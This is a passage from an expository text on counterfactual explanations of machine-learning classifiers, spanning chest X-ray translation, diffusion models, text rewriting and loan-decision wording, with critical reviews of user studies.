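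The training works as follows:

1. One generator, *G*, turns normal X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia, and a second, *F*, does the reverse.
2. Two discriminators compare the results with real X-rays of the target class.
3. Each generator translates the other's results back, and the program measures how far they are from the originals. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the class.
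4. Each generator also receives images that already belong to its target class, and should return them unchanged.
5. The classifier scores every translated image, and the program penalises the generators if the score is wrong.

The first four steps belong to the ordinary CycleGAN, and Mertes and colleagues added the fifth. With the weights they chose, the full objective is

*L*GAN(*G*) + *L*GAN(*F*) + 10 × *L*cycle + *L*identity + *L*counter

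The generators minimise this sum, while the discriminators maximise the first two terms. *L*cycle and *L*identity are the average pixel differences from steps 3 and 4. The last term comes from step 5:

*L*counter = average of ‖*C*(*G*(*x*)) − (0, 1)‖² + average of ‖*C*(*F*(*y*)) − (1, 0)‖²

Here *x* is a normal X-ray, *y* is one with pneumonia, and *C* gives the classifier's probabilities for "normal" and "pneumonia". The classifier stays fixed. After training, the program explains an X-ray with a single pass through a generator.

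The penalty continues past the decision boundary. If the classifier gives a translated image probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the decision has flipped to pneumonia, but the penalty is still 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The generator therefore learns to add cloudiness until the classifier is almost certain. Mertes and colleagues wanted this because a strong change is easier for a layperson to see. They suggest a target such as (0.49, 0.51) for explanations closer to the boundary, and warn that experts may find the current ones exaggerated. A doctor who sees a lung turn almost white learns that cloudiness matters, but not how much is needed to change the classifier's decision.

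The translated X-ray changed the classifier's decision for 94.7% of the 2,972 test images. The rate was 99.8% for images labelled normal and 87.2% for those labelled pneumonia. An ordinary CycleGAN, trained without the classifier, changed the decision for only 37.8% of images. It had learned how sick and healthy lungs differ in the data, but that was usually not enough to change this classifier's decision.

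But the jump from 37.8% to 94.7% may come from changes that people can't see. *L*counter rewards anything that changes the classifier's output, including a faint pattern like those in adversarial examples. A translated X-ray could contain both visible clouds and such a pattern, and the pattern might be what flips the decision. The discriminators make this less likely but don't rule it out. An engineer could check by pasting only the cloudy area into the original X-ray, or by slightly blurring the translated one, and running the classifier again.

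### Guessing the classifier's diagnosis

Mertes and colleagues then tested the images on laypeople recruited online. They analysed the answers of 118 participants, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. One group saw the counterfactual X-rays. The other two groups saw the output of LIME or LRP, methods that highlight the areas that mattered most to the classifier without showing what would have to change there.

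Each participant got 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misdiagnosed, and could move a slider to blend the original into the explanation. They gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual diagnosis. Mertes and colleagues asked for both their own diagnosis and the prediction because people in a pilot study had often assumed that the AI reasoned as they did.

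The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions better than the other two groups, by about 1.5 standard deviations in each comparison. They were also more satisfied with the explanations. They were more confident than the other groups when they predicted correctly, but not when they were wrong. People who saw LIME's highlights trusted the system about as much as people who saw counterfactuals, even though they predicted its decisions much less accurately.

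The prediction result is limited evidence that participants understood the classifier, because they saw the explanation while predicting and the counterfactual was meant to show the opposite class. If the slider made the lungs clearer, the classifier had probably said "pneumonia" about the original. Highlighted areas don't give this clue. A participant who knew that cloudiness suggests pneumonia could therefore infer the answer from the direction of the change, but might still fail on an X-ray without an explanation. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the counterfactuals helped or the highlights confused people.

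Better evidence comes from what participants wrote after the prediction task. When asked what the AI pays attention to, the counterfactual group mentioned cloudy or clear lungs more often than the LRP group (by 0.85 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 0.66). People who had seen highlights often named other organs, such as the heart or abdomen. The researchers scored the answers on the assumption that the classifier relied on cloudiness, which is likely because its training labels separated cloudy lungs from normal ones. So people probably learned from the counterfactuals what the classifier responds to. Mertes and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest in tasks like this one, where texture matters more than location.

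### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent work on images uses diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual, the program starts from the original photo with some noise added, which keeps the general layout, and adjusts each noise-removal step to move the image toward the desired class.

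DiME was the first method to steer this process with the classifier's gradients, according to *FiRe* (2026). The difficulty is that an ordinary classifier has learned from clean images and may give meaningless results on noisy ones. DiME therefore completes the picture before it consults the classifier, and does so again at every step. If the process has 60 steps, that takes roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 rounds of noise removal. A faster version, FastDiME, estimates the clean picture in one go. Each of its steps has three parts:

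1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image, *x*ₜ, and the program subtracts it to estimate the clean image: *x̂* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*) × predicted noise) / √*a*. The number *a* is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
2. The program runs the classifier on *x̂* and computes the gradient *g* of λ₁ × classification loss + λ₂ × distance from the original.
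3. The diffusion model removes a little noise as usual, and the program also moves the image against the gradient: *x*ₜ₋₁ = usual next image − *s* × *g* + a little fresh noise. The number *s* sets the strength of the correction.

Step 2 uses the same two terms as Wachter and colleagues' search, but the diffusion model also repeatedly adjusts the image to look more like a photo.

The shortcut in step 1 can estimate the image wrongly. Suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.6 and the noise is 0.5. With *a* = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model predicts the noise as 0.4, the program estimates the pixel at (0.78 − 0.24) / 0.8 = 0.675, which is 0.075 too high. Early in the process, when *a* might be 0.1, the same mistake shifts the estimate by 0.3. The classifier then judges a different picture from the one the process will produce. *FiRe* notes that such errors can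 make the gradients unstable and that FastDiME does little to keep changes local.

Another method that *FiRe* reviews starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to turn the resulting unreadable change into a readable, more meaningful one. However, the readable part may come from the diffusion model.

### Keeping the rest of the picture still

Suppose a classifier labels a face "not smiling", and the program that explains this decision returns a smiling face with lighter skin and hair in a different position. A user would probably think the smile changed the decision, but she might be wrong. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, criticise earlier methods for such "entangled and widely dispersed" changes. Their program alters only a region chosen in advance, using the classifier to guide how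 it fills that region in. A user can mark the region by hand to test whether changing it is enough to flip the decision. If she marks only the mouth and the decision flips, a change to the mouth was enough.

Newer methods also try to limit unwanted changes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) lists properties that a good image explanation should have and combines several mechanisms to achieve them. It tests the result on synthetic and real data. Synthetic images are useful because researchers can decide which feature goes with which class, then check whether the explanation finds it. *MaskDiME* (2026) adjusts the editable region while the diffusion model runs, and reports state-of-the-art results in several visual domains while using little memory. *CLEAR* (October 2026) explicitly aims to preserve regions accurately.

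These methods restrict where the image changes, but much of what appears there still depends on the generative model. Within the mouth region, the program could add teeth, lipstick and a shadow along with the smile. Restricting changes to one region can also hide what the classifier relies on, much as fixing an applicant's race did in the law-school example. If the classifier relies partly on hair, an explanation confined to the mouth won't show it. Finding everything that matters would require trying several regions.

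*FiRe* notes that several recent methods use text prompts or extra supervision in addition to the classifier. With a prompt such as "a smiling face", the image partly reflects what the text-to-image model has learned about smiles. The result may be easier to name but reveal less about the classifier.

### Switching a named concept

A program that edits a concept directly doesn't have to guess what changed. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into a diffusion model through a "concept bottleneck", a layer whose units stand for concepts that people can name. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant parts of the image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the method changed the classifier's decision at least as often as competing methods did, and its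 images were less distorted and closer to the originals.

Since the user chose the concept, she knows its name before she sees the picture. But the method explains only classifiers built this way, and can't be applied to one that a hospital or bank already uses. The model also preserves correlations between features, so switching on one concept may change others. This makes the picture more realistic, but the user may doubt which change mattered, just as she may when several attributes in a loan file change together.

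An engineer could look in an existing network for a hidden unit, or a combination of units, that responds to a recognisable pattern such as stripes. She could then set it to zero while the network processes a picture of a zebra. If the label changed from "zebra" to "horse", the explanation would be "If the network had not detected stripes, it would have labelled this a horse." This method needs no generative model and tests the classifier directly.

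However, the sentence depends on the unit's name being accurate. If the unit also responds to fences and piano keys, "stripes" is too narrow a description. If other units also carry information about stripes, switching off one may leave the classifier's output unchanged even though stripes matter a great deal. The altered internal state may also be one that no picture could produce. An edit to a hidden unit can therefore be completely faithful to the network and still mislead someone who trusts the unit's name.

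The evidence that concepts help people is weak. CoCoX, which explains images through concepts, did best when Akula and colleagues compared it with nine other methods or conditions. But Delaney and colleagues observe that one of the two experiments included only 20 experts, apparently divided among ten groups. CoCoX's result in that experiment would then rest on two people who each saw five test images.

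### Showing what makes no difference

A counterfactual that mentions only income doesn't show the applicant whether her employment record also counted. An alterfactual explanation shows which features the classifier ignores by changing them without changing the decision. The bank that looks only at income might tell her that "even with 40 years of employment, you would have been refused."

In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), Mertes, Huber and colleagues present a program they built to generate such explanations for images. They define an alterfactual as an altered instance that is as far as possible from the original, but that the classifier puts in the same class and at the same distance from the decision boundary. The distance condition is meant to ensure that only irrelevant features change, but Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee this. For example, the bank that counts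 both attributes gives the applicant a score of −1.2 for £30,000 and two years, and would give the same score for no income and 9.5 years. The second instance meets the definition even though both attributes matter, because the two changes cancel each other.

The classifier in the experiment distinguished ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale images with 96.7% accuracy. GANs trained for the experiment generated counterfactual and alterfactual explanations. The counterfactuals added or removed the boot's shaft, while the alterfactuals changed features such as the shoe's colour or the shaft's width. On a scale where 1 means two images look the same, counterfactuals scored 0.90 for similarity to the original and alterfactuals scored 0.32. The classifier assigned the intended class to 87.7% of the counterfactuals and 96.2% of the alterfactuals.

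They divided 131 people aged 18 to 29 into four groups, who saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both, or no explanation. Each person predicted the classifier's decision on eight shoes, half of which it had got wrong. The differences in accuracy, in standard deviations, were:

| Group | Advantage over no explanation | Advantage over counterfactuals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alterfactuals | 0.79 | 0.51 |
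| Both kinds | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Mertes and colleagues report no significant advantage for counterfactuals alone over no explanation. The advantage of alterfactuals over counterfactuals is also uncertain, since its p-value of 0.042 would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing four groups with one another, though the other three differences would.

After making their predictions, participants rated how relevant four features were to the classifier, and the groups didn't differ. People who saw no explanation already did well, probably because everyone knows how boots and sneakers differ, so there was little room for improvement. Participants were about equally satisfied with all the explanations, with averages between 3.54 and 3.65, although some had helped more with the predictions than others.

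If alterfactuals improved participants' predictions without improving their knowledge of the features, they may have revealed the answers. The GAN learned to make each alterfactual look like a member of the class the classifier had assigned. When the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual may have looked more like a boot than the original did, and participants could see it while predicting. Testing participants on new shoes without explanations would show whether they had learned anything general. The contrast with the X-ray study also suggests that counterfactual images help more when people don't already know what separates the classes.

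### What people change when they hold the pen

All these programs rely on somebody's assumption about what a good change looks like. Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the changes themselves. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another five kinds of doodle: bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. They then picked 50 digits and 30 doodles at random from the images the networks got wrong.

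The participants were computer science students in Dublin, 42 for the digits and five for the doodles. For each image, the student learned the network's label and the correct one, then edited the picture with a digital pen and eraser "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of the digit group was instead told to make the smallest possible changes. Delaney and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same images: Wachter and colleagues' search, Dhurandhar and colleagues' search with a reconstruction term, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and REVISE.

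People made larger changes to the digits than every algorithm except REVISE. REVISE's changes were larger than people's by the sum of absolute pixel differences, and about the same by Euclidean distance. Students who had to make the smallest possible changes made smaller ones, but these were still larger than those of the other three algorithms. In a pilot study of doodles with five participants, people again made much larger edits than the algorithms. They added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had taken for a mushroom. Three of the algorithms altered a few pixels, with no visible effect, and REVISE found no counterfactual.

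The digits people edited also resembled typical members of the correct class. Delaney and colleagues measured the network's confidence in the new label while randomly switching off parts of the network. Average confidence was 0.94 for people's edits and no more than 0.66 for any algorithm. By another measure, which compares how the network processes two images, people's edits were closest to typical examples of the class. But two algorithms did better than people in a check of how well the digits fitted in with their nearest neighbours in the data. REVISE scored 0.32 and the prototype method 0.08, while people scored 0.06.

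Delaney and colleagues averaged everyone's edits of an image into a single picture before comparing it with the algorithms' results. Averaging can't exaggerate the size of the edits, because the average picture is never further from the original than the individual pictures are on average. But it can make the edits look more typical by smoothing out one person's shaky line or odd idea, so the finding about typicality is less certain than the finding about size.

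Delaney and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that people prefer explanations close to a typical example of the other class, since nobody compared two explanations or learned from one. The students never found out whether an edit had worked, so they had good reason to go well past a decision boundary they couldn't see. The tool may have contributed too, because a pen makes it easy to add a stroke but hard to lighten a hundred pixels slightly. The network had also misclassified every image, so "the other class" was always the correct one. The students were therefore correcting, for example, a badly written 5, which is a different task from showing why a clear 5 isn't a 3.

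The edits people draw could easily differ from the edits they learn from. A perfect 5 next to a bad one shows readers what a 5 looks like, which they already know. A small repair, just enough to change the network's decision, would show them where its decision boundary lies, provided they can see the repair. Kuhl and colleagues' result in favour of the closest counterfactuals gives some support to this, though it didn't involve images. An experimenter could test it for digits by showing people's edits to one group and small visible edits to another, then asking both groups to predict the network's decisions on new digits.

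The study more firmly supports another conclusion, that people think about changes to a picture in terms of parts. Participants added rotor blades and missing pieces of pizza, which are parts anyone can name. This is a reason to prefer methods that edit parts, regardless of how large the edits should be.

Examples from another class don't necessarily help either. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested 1,150 users of an online drawing game in which a network guesses what the user has drawn. When the network failed to recognise, say, an avocado, some users saw other people's avocados and others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as pears. Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the system better, but drawings from other classes didn't consistently have this effect. Cai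 and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people, while Delaney and colleagues add that seeing up to three different classes at once may have been confusing. The study measured perceived understanding, so it doesn't show which group would have predicted the network's next guess better.

### Words in place of pixels

Texts fall between tables and images. A word means something on its own, unlike a pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it more than the meaning of an income depends on the other entries in a loan file. Suppose a classifier labels this film review negative: "The plot was dull, but the acting saved it." A program replaces "dull" with "gripping" and the label becomes positive. The change is small and easy to describe, but the new sentence makes no sense, because "saved it" implies a flaw and the sentence no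 longer mentions one. Other swaps break the grammar, as when "an awful film" becomes "an great film".

A better writer would produce "The plot was gripping, and the acting matched it." This reads naturally, but two things have changed, and the reader can't tell whether the classifier responded to "gripping" or to the loss of "but". As with a loan file, a program can test this by undoing each change separately. The intermediate sentences can sound odd because the reader doesn't have to see them.

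Language models are good at producing natural sentences, and *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses them to explain separate, smaller text classifiers. Its method, iFlip, has a language model rewrite the text to get the desired label, then runs the classifier on the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that seem to affect its prediction most, or the language model's own written criticism. iFlip stops at the first success because further rewriting sometimes undoes it.

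The table compares iFlip, using written criticism, with a simple method that asks the language model once for a minimal edit. Both used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Similarity measures how close the old and new texts are in meaning, and a score of 1 means they have the same meaning.

| Task | Label changed, one attempt | Label changed, iFlip | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
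| Film reviews: positive or negative | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News: topic | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the first sentence | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the second sentence | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For sentence pairs, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Film reviews are easy to turn into counterfactuals because a few words express the opinion. A news story about football can't become one about business without changing most of what it describes, so the counterfactual is less similar to the original. It is valid, but it is almost a different text, and a reader learns little from it except that football belongs under sport.

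Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the older methods. Some edits were incomplete, changing only part of the references to a person or organisation, and others didn't suit the context. iFlip's repeated attempts fixed many of these faults. But even when given the important words, the language models often rephrased whole sentences instead of focusing on those words, which makes it hard to say what the explanation is about.

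Another reason for caution is that much of the improvement from feedback seems to come from prompting the language model to try something else, rather than from information about the classifier. When a smaller language model edited the first sentence of a pair, 50.8% of attempts succeeded without feedback. Pointing to the words ranked most important by SHAP, a standard method, raised this to 58.7%, but pointing to random words raised it to 67.2%. Random words also beat the three other ranking methods on this task. On average across tasks, important words worked slightly better than the least important ones, with 11% fewer edits. The final check ensures that the label changes, but it doesn't ensure that the edit identifies what the classifier relied on.

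In a user study, three people rated explanations of ten news items on a six-point scale. Average satisfaction was 5.13 for iFlip and below 3 for two other methods. Three raters are too few to show much about readers in general. The study also measured only whether the raters liked the explanations, and they did not have to predict how the classifier would label another story.

### When the language model explains its own decision

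In iFlip, the language model writes counterfactuals to explain another classifier's decisions. People also use language models as classifiers, and can then ask the model itself what would have changed its answer. The reply is in fluent sentences, with no search needed and no image to interpret, so it is about as readable as a counterfactual can be. It may still be false, but an experimenter can easily test it by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer and checking whether the decision changes.

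Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant at £30,000 and would approve her from £42,000. An explanation that £80,000 would have been enough is valid but gives her very little information about where the boundary is, while an explanation that £32,000 would have been enough is false. Mayne and colleagues tested this kind of self-explanation in 2025 and found both faults. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that changed far more than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little to alter the decision. Wang and colleagues cite this work because they found the same conflict between validity and small edits in texts.

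These results suggest that making the decisions doesn't enable a language model to report its own decision boundary reliably. A program can correct this by treating the model's answer as a first candidate. If an income of £80,000 works and £32,000 doesn't, the program can try the midpoint, £56,000, then £44,000 if that works, and keep halving the range, each time in a new conversation. This assumes that a higher income never hurts the application and that the model gives the same answer when it sees the same file twice. The applicant would then get an explanation that the program has checked against the model's decisions.

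## Reporting the result: whole instance, changed attributes or a range

After the search and the checks, the program has a complete counterfactual instance, with a value for every input. The bank still has to decide how much of it the applicant should read. Suppose it rounds her new income up to £43,000 and leaves her two years of employment unchanged, which gives a score of 0.1 and an approval. It could report this in at least four ways:

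| Form | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Attribute only | "Your income was too low." |
| Changed attributes | "With an income of £43,000, you would have got the loan." |
| Whole instance | "We would have approved an application with an income of £43,000 and two years of employment." |
| Range | "We would have approved any application with an income of at least £43,000 and at least two years of employment." |

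All four statements are true of the bank's formula, but they don't let her predict the same things.

For decades, American lenders have explained rejections by listing a few attributes. The law requires them to give rejected applicants "specific reasons", in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares these notices with counterfactuals, since both pick out a few attributes and leave out the rest. The notices can be very vague. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

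The same interpretation suggests a way to choose the reasons without using the decision boundary. The lender compares the applicant's points for each attribute with the average for people who only just passed, and names the biggest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 3.8 points for income (£38,000) and 1.4 for employment (3.5 years). The applicant got 3 and 0.8, so she is 0.8 points short on income and 0.6 on employment, and the lender lists income first. These reasons are closer than a counterfactual to the "core reasons" that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh ask for, but she can't tell from them how much more she would have to earn.

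### The values that have to stay the same

Stating only the changed attributes makes the result easiest to read, and Wachter and colleagues do this for their law students and diabetes patients. Their general definition requires all other variables to stay the same, but the sentences their program generates omit this condition. It matters in the loan example because an income just over £42,000 is enough with two years of employment, but an applicant with one year would need just over £46,000.

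Barocas and colleagues describe how this could mislead someone. Suppose the bank counts only the years with the current employer. The applicant reads that £43,000 would have been enough, finds a new job that pays £45,000, and applies again in her first week. Her score is 4.5 + 0 − 5 = −0.5, and the bank refuses her again. In a new job she would have needed more than £50,000. She followed the sentence's apparent advice, and may not have known that the bank considered her employment.

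The whole instance would have warned her, because it lists the two years, but she would have had to find the difference between the two files herself. That is easy with two attributes and tedious with the 58 that the forest for Mashable articles used. Wachter and colleagues cite an estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory.

The whole instance also doesn't show which unchanged values matter. The second bank, which approves everyone who earns more than £42,000 and ignores employment, would list the two years as well. An applicant there might turn down a better job to protect an employment record that has no effect on the decision. The short sentence has the opposite risk, because it can lead her to change something she should have kept.

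Putting the old and new values side by side, with the changes in colour, makes the difference easy to find. This doesn't solve the second problem, but a program could, by starting from the finished counterfactual and varying the unchanged attributes one at a time to see whether the decision flips. With an income of £43,000, the first bank's approval lasts until her employment falls to 1.75 years. The bank could then write: "With an income of £43,000, you would have got the loan, as long as you had been with your employer for more than a year and nine months." At the second bank, no change in employment flips the decision, so the bank can leave employment out of its sentence. Because the program varies only one attribute at a time, it can miss attributes that matter only in combination.

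None of the user studies below isolates whether listing the unchanged attributes helps people understand a counterfactual. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same counterfactuals, listing the unchanged attributes for only one group, and asking both to predict decisions about applicants whose other attributes differ. I would guess that the short form is faster and that the longer one prevents mistakes like the one about the new job.

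### What one counterfactual supports

A valid counterfactual proves that the classifier would approve one particular instance. Because that instance differs from the refused one only in the changed attributes, it also proves that the decision depends on at least one of them. If only income changed, for example, the decision depends on income.

An applicant who knows that her counterfactual is the closest one can also rule out smaller changes, so the wording matters. She can infer that £38,000 would have failed from "The lowest income that would have been enough is just over £42,000", but not from "With £43,000, you would have got the loan". Barocas and colleagues say that, at a minimum, companies should disclose how they generate their explanations. Few applicants would read a description of a distance function, but the words "the lowest income" give them the part of the method they can use.

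Wachter and colleagues apply similar reasoning to race. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depends on race. Otherwise, restoring the original race would produce a closer counterfactual with the same new decision. This argument fails for methods that don't minimise distance, such as those that copy values from a real neighbour, and for searches that stop at a local minimum. In those cases, the check is to restore the original race and run the classifier again. If the refusal comes back, the decision depends on race. Wachter and colleagues add that dependence on race doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since the law sometimes allows a justification.

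If a counterfactual leaves an attribute unchanged, that doesn't show that the decision didn't depend on it. Suppose a third bank uses the first bank's formula but deducts 0.5 points from Black applicants. A Black applicant with an income of £35,000 and two years of employment scores 3.5 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 5 = −1.2. Changing only her race would raise this to −0.7, which is still a refusal. Raising her income by just over £12,000 would get her the loan, at a distance of about 1.2 if the MAD of income is £10,000. Changing her race and raising her income by just over £7,000 would also work, but the distance is about 1.7 if a change of category counts as 1. The closest counterfactual therefore changes only her income, to just over £47,000. The explanation doesn't mention race, although a white applicant with the same employment would have needed just over £42,000.

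The longer forms don't expose the deduction either. The whole instance lists her race as unchanged, which she could easily misread as a sign that it didn't matter. A range could even state that the bank would approve applicants of any race with an income of £48,000 or more and at least two years of employment. That would be true, because people with that income pass despite the deduction.

Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. An auditor with access to the third bank's classifier could change only the race in thousands of files and count how many decisions flip. Among people with two years of employment, decisions would flip only at incomes between £42,000 and £47,000.

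### Points and ranges

A point counterfactual gives one exact value for each attribute, while a range counterfactual gives a lower and an upper limit. If the method is sound, the classifier approves every combination of values within the limits. (Not every method guarantees this. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, name two, LORE and LEWIS, that don't.)

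On a chart of income and employment, such a range is a rectangle, but the bank's decision boundary slopes, so no rectangle can cover all the approved applicants. The range that starts at £43,000 and two years leaves out someone with £39,000 and three years, who scores 0.1 and gets the loan. If the program lowers the employment limit to one year, it has to raise the income limit to just over £46,000. Falling within the range is therefore enough to get the loan but not necessary, and the applicant may wrongly assume that everyone outside it fails. Upper limits can mislead in the same way, since "between £43,000 and £60,000" suggests that £61,000 would be too much, even if the program merely stopped searching at £60,000.

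VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether people understand ranges better than points. They trained a random forest to approve or reject loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. A program called FACET produced a point and a range for each of twelve rejected applications. They recruited 252 participants online in the United States and divided them into six groups. Each group saw either points or ranges, shown as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

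The participants answered twelve questions, four of each type:

- **Alteration:** which of two changes is more likely to get this application approved, or would neither help?
- **Prediction:** how would the algorithm decide on this new application?
- **Sensitivity:** this new application was approved; which of its four attributes, if changed slightly, is most likely to lead to a rejection?

People who saw ranges did far better on all three types, and also felt that they understood more.

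| Measure | Ranges | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Perceived understanding (out of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Confidence in predictions (out of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

The score for points is very low. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 4.3 out of 12, if a prediction counted as correct whenever it was on the right side of "accepted" or "rejected". The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the points helped.

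The participants' comments suggest why they found ranges easier. Of the 127 people with ranges, 59 described checking whether each value fell within its limits, and 42 described looking for the attribute with the least "wiggle room". Of the 125 people with points, 45 judged by whether the new values were close to the recommended ones, but nobody had told them how close was close enough. Closeness also doesn't determine the outcome, because an application on the wrong side of the boundary can be nearer to the recommended values than one on the right side.

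However, the questions suited range explanations very well. VanNostrand and colleagues had built them from the explanation, which participants could see while they answered. For a sensitivity question, they took an application that matched the explanation and moved one value close to the end of its approved range. Participants who had the ranges only had to find that value, but a point explanation didn't give the limits or any way to work them out.

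So the test largely measured whether people could read an explanation that contained the answer. The end of a range also isn't always a decision boundary. For example, an applicant with an income of £43,500 and six years of employment could lose more than £17,000 of that income before the bank refused her, even though the loan range above makes it seem that she has almost no room for a lower income.

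Looking up an answer is still useful, because a real applicant can keep the bank's letter and consult it before she changes jobs. If the letter gives a range, she would know that two years of employment are enough and one may not be. But looking up the answer doesn't give her the understanding she would need to predict decisions outside the range or without the letter.

The three styles of presentation made no significant difference to objective or perceived understanding. For objective understanding, a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence of no effect. People shown number lines took 6 minutes on average to finish the questions, while those shown sentences took more than 8. All three styles used the same colours and contained the same information, including the attributes that didn't change, which the sentences put in brackets at the end. The study therefore can't show what happens when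 an explanation leaves those attributes out.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test in a second experiment, which asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. The forest predicted a price, not a class, so the counterfactuals showed what would have to change for the predicted price to fall by €50,000. Each participant got one of four treatments: no explanation, importance scores for each attribute, a point counterfactual or a range counterfactual. The ranges covered 10% of each attribute's scale.

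In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the house, the forest's prediction and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The group with points came close (p = 0.079), and the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. The difference in significance between ranges and points isn't evidence that ranges work better, although Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show" the superiority of ranges.

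The next 20 rounds are more relevant to understanding. Participants saw only the house and predicted both its true price and the forest's estimate, then saw the answers and the explanation. No group did significantly better than any other at either task. So there was no sign that people had learned how the forest worked, even after 20 rounds with explanations and further feedback after each prediction.

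In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between the forest's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the forest more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when all ten attributes of the house were visible. Röber and colleagues interpret this as greater trust. People tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates, so relying more on the forest was probably sensible here. Relying as much on a worse model would be dangerous.

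The two experiments are compatible. VanNostrand and colleagues found a large benefit while people had the ranges in front of them, and Röber and colleagues found none when people had to predict the model's output without them. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since predicting a price from ten attributes is harder than predicting a yes-or-no decision from four. The evidence supports giving people ranges to consult, but not the claim that people learn how the model works from them.

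### Several counterfactuals and room to explore

A bank can also give the applicant several counterfactuals. Suppose she reads that an income of just over £42,000 would have been enough with two years of employment, and that just over five years would have been enough with £30,000. She now knows that both attributes matter. If she assumes a straight boundary, she can also work out that each extra year of employment is worth about £4,000 of income. A third counterfactual on the same line would do little more than confirm this, so which counterfactuals the bank chooses can matter more than how many it shows.

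According to VanNostrand and colleagues' summary of a loan experiment that Bove and colleagues published in 2023, people who saw several counterfactuals had better objective and perceived understanding than people who saw one. This is encouraging, but some improvement is to be expected because several counterfactuals contain more information than one. The comparison also doesn't show at what number the benefit stops.

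The bank could let the applicant explore instead of choosing for her. Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) point out that the interactive version often gave people more information than the static one, so they tried to separate the effect of having control from the effect of having more information.

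The participants, 64 students in technical subjects, had 30 minutes to work out which of five columns, labelled A to E, affected an outcome called F. Only A, B and C did. The students could pick any of ten instances and ask for counterfactuals as often as they liked. The program showed ten counterfactuals at a time below the original instance, with a dash for every unchanged value. One group had only these options. A second group could also use sliders to make changes to a column more or less likely, or to rule them out. For a third group, the program set the sliders at random.

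| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Perceived understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with their own sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the classifier any better. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood less. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that operating the sliders took attention the students needed for the counterfactuals. The students ruled out a third of the possible column changes, perhaps to keep the task manageable.

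This doesn't show that exploration is useless, because every group could explore. Even those with fixed settings requested roughly 30 sets of ten counterfactuals. The classifier was also simple, and scores were high in all three groups, which left less room for improvement. A small benefit would have been hard to detect with about 21 students per group.

The sliders also gave students control over the search, which is an awkward way to ask about a classifier. An applicant who wonders whether £38,000 would be enough wants to type in that income and see the decision, not adjust the weight of income in a distance function. Some companies offer tools like this, and Barocas and colleagues mention a credit score simulator from Credit Karma, an American financial website. With such a tool, she could check the effect of the new job before resigning from the old one. Kölmel and colleagues didn't test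 this, since their students couldn't enter their own instances.

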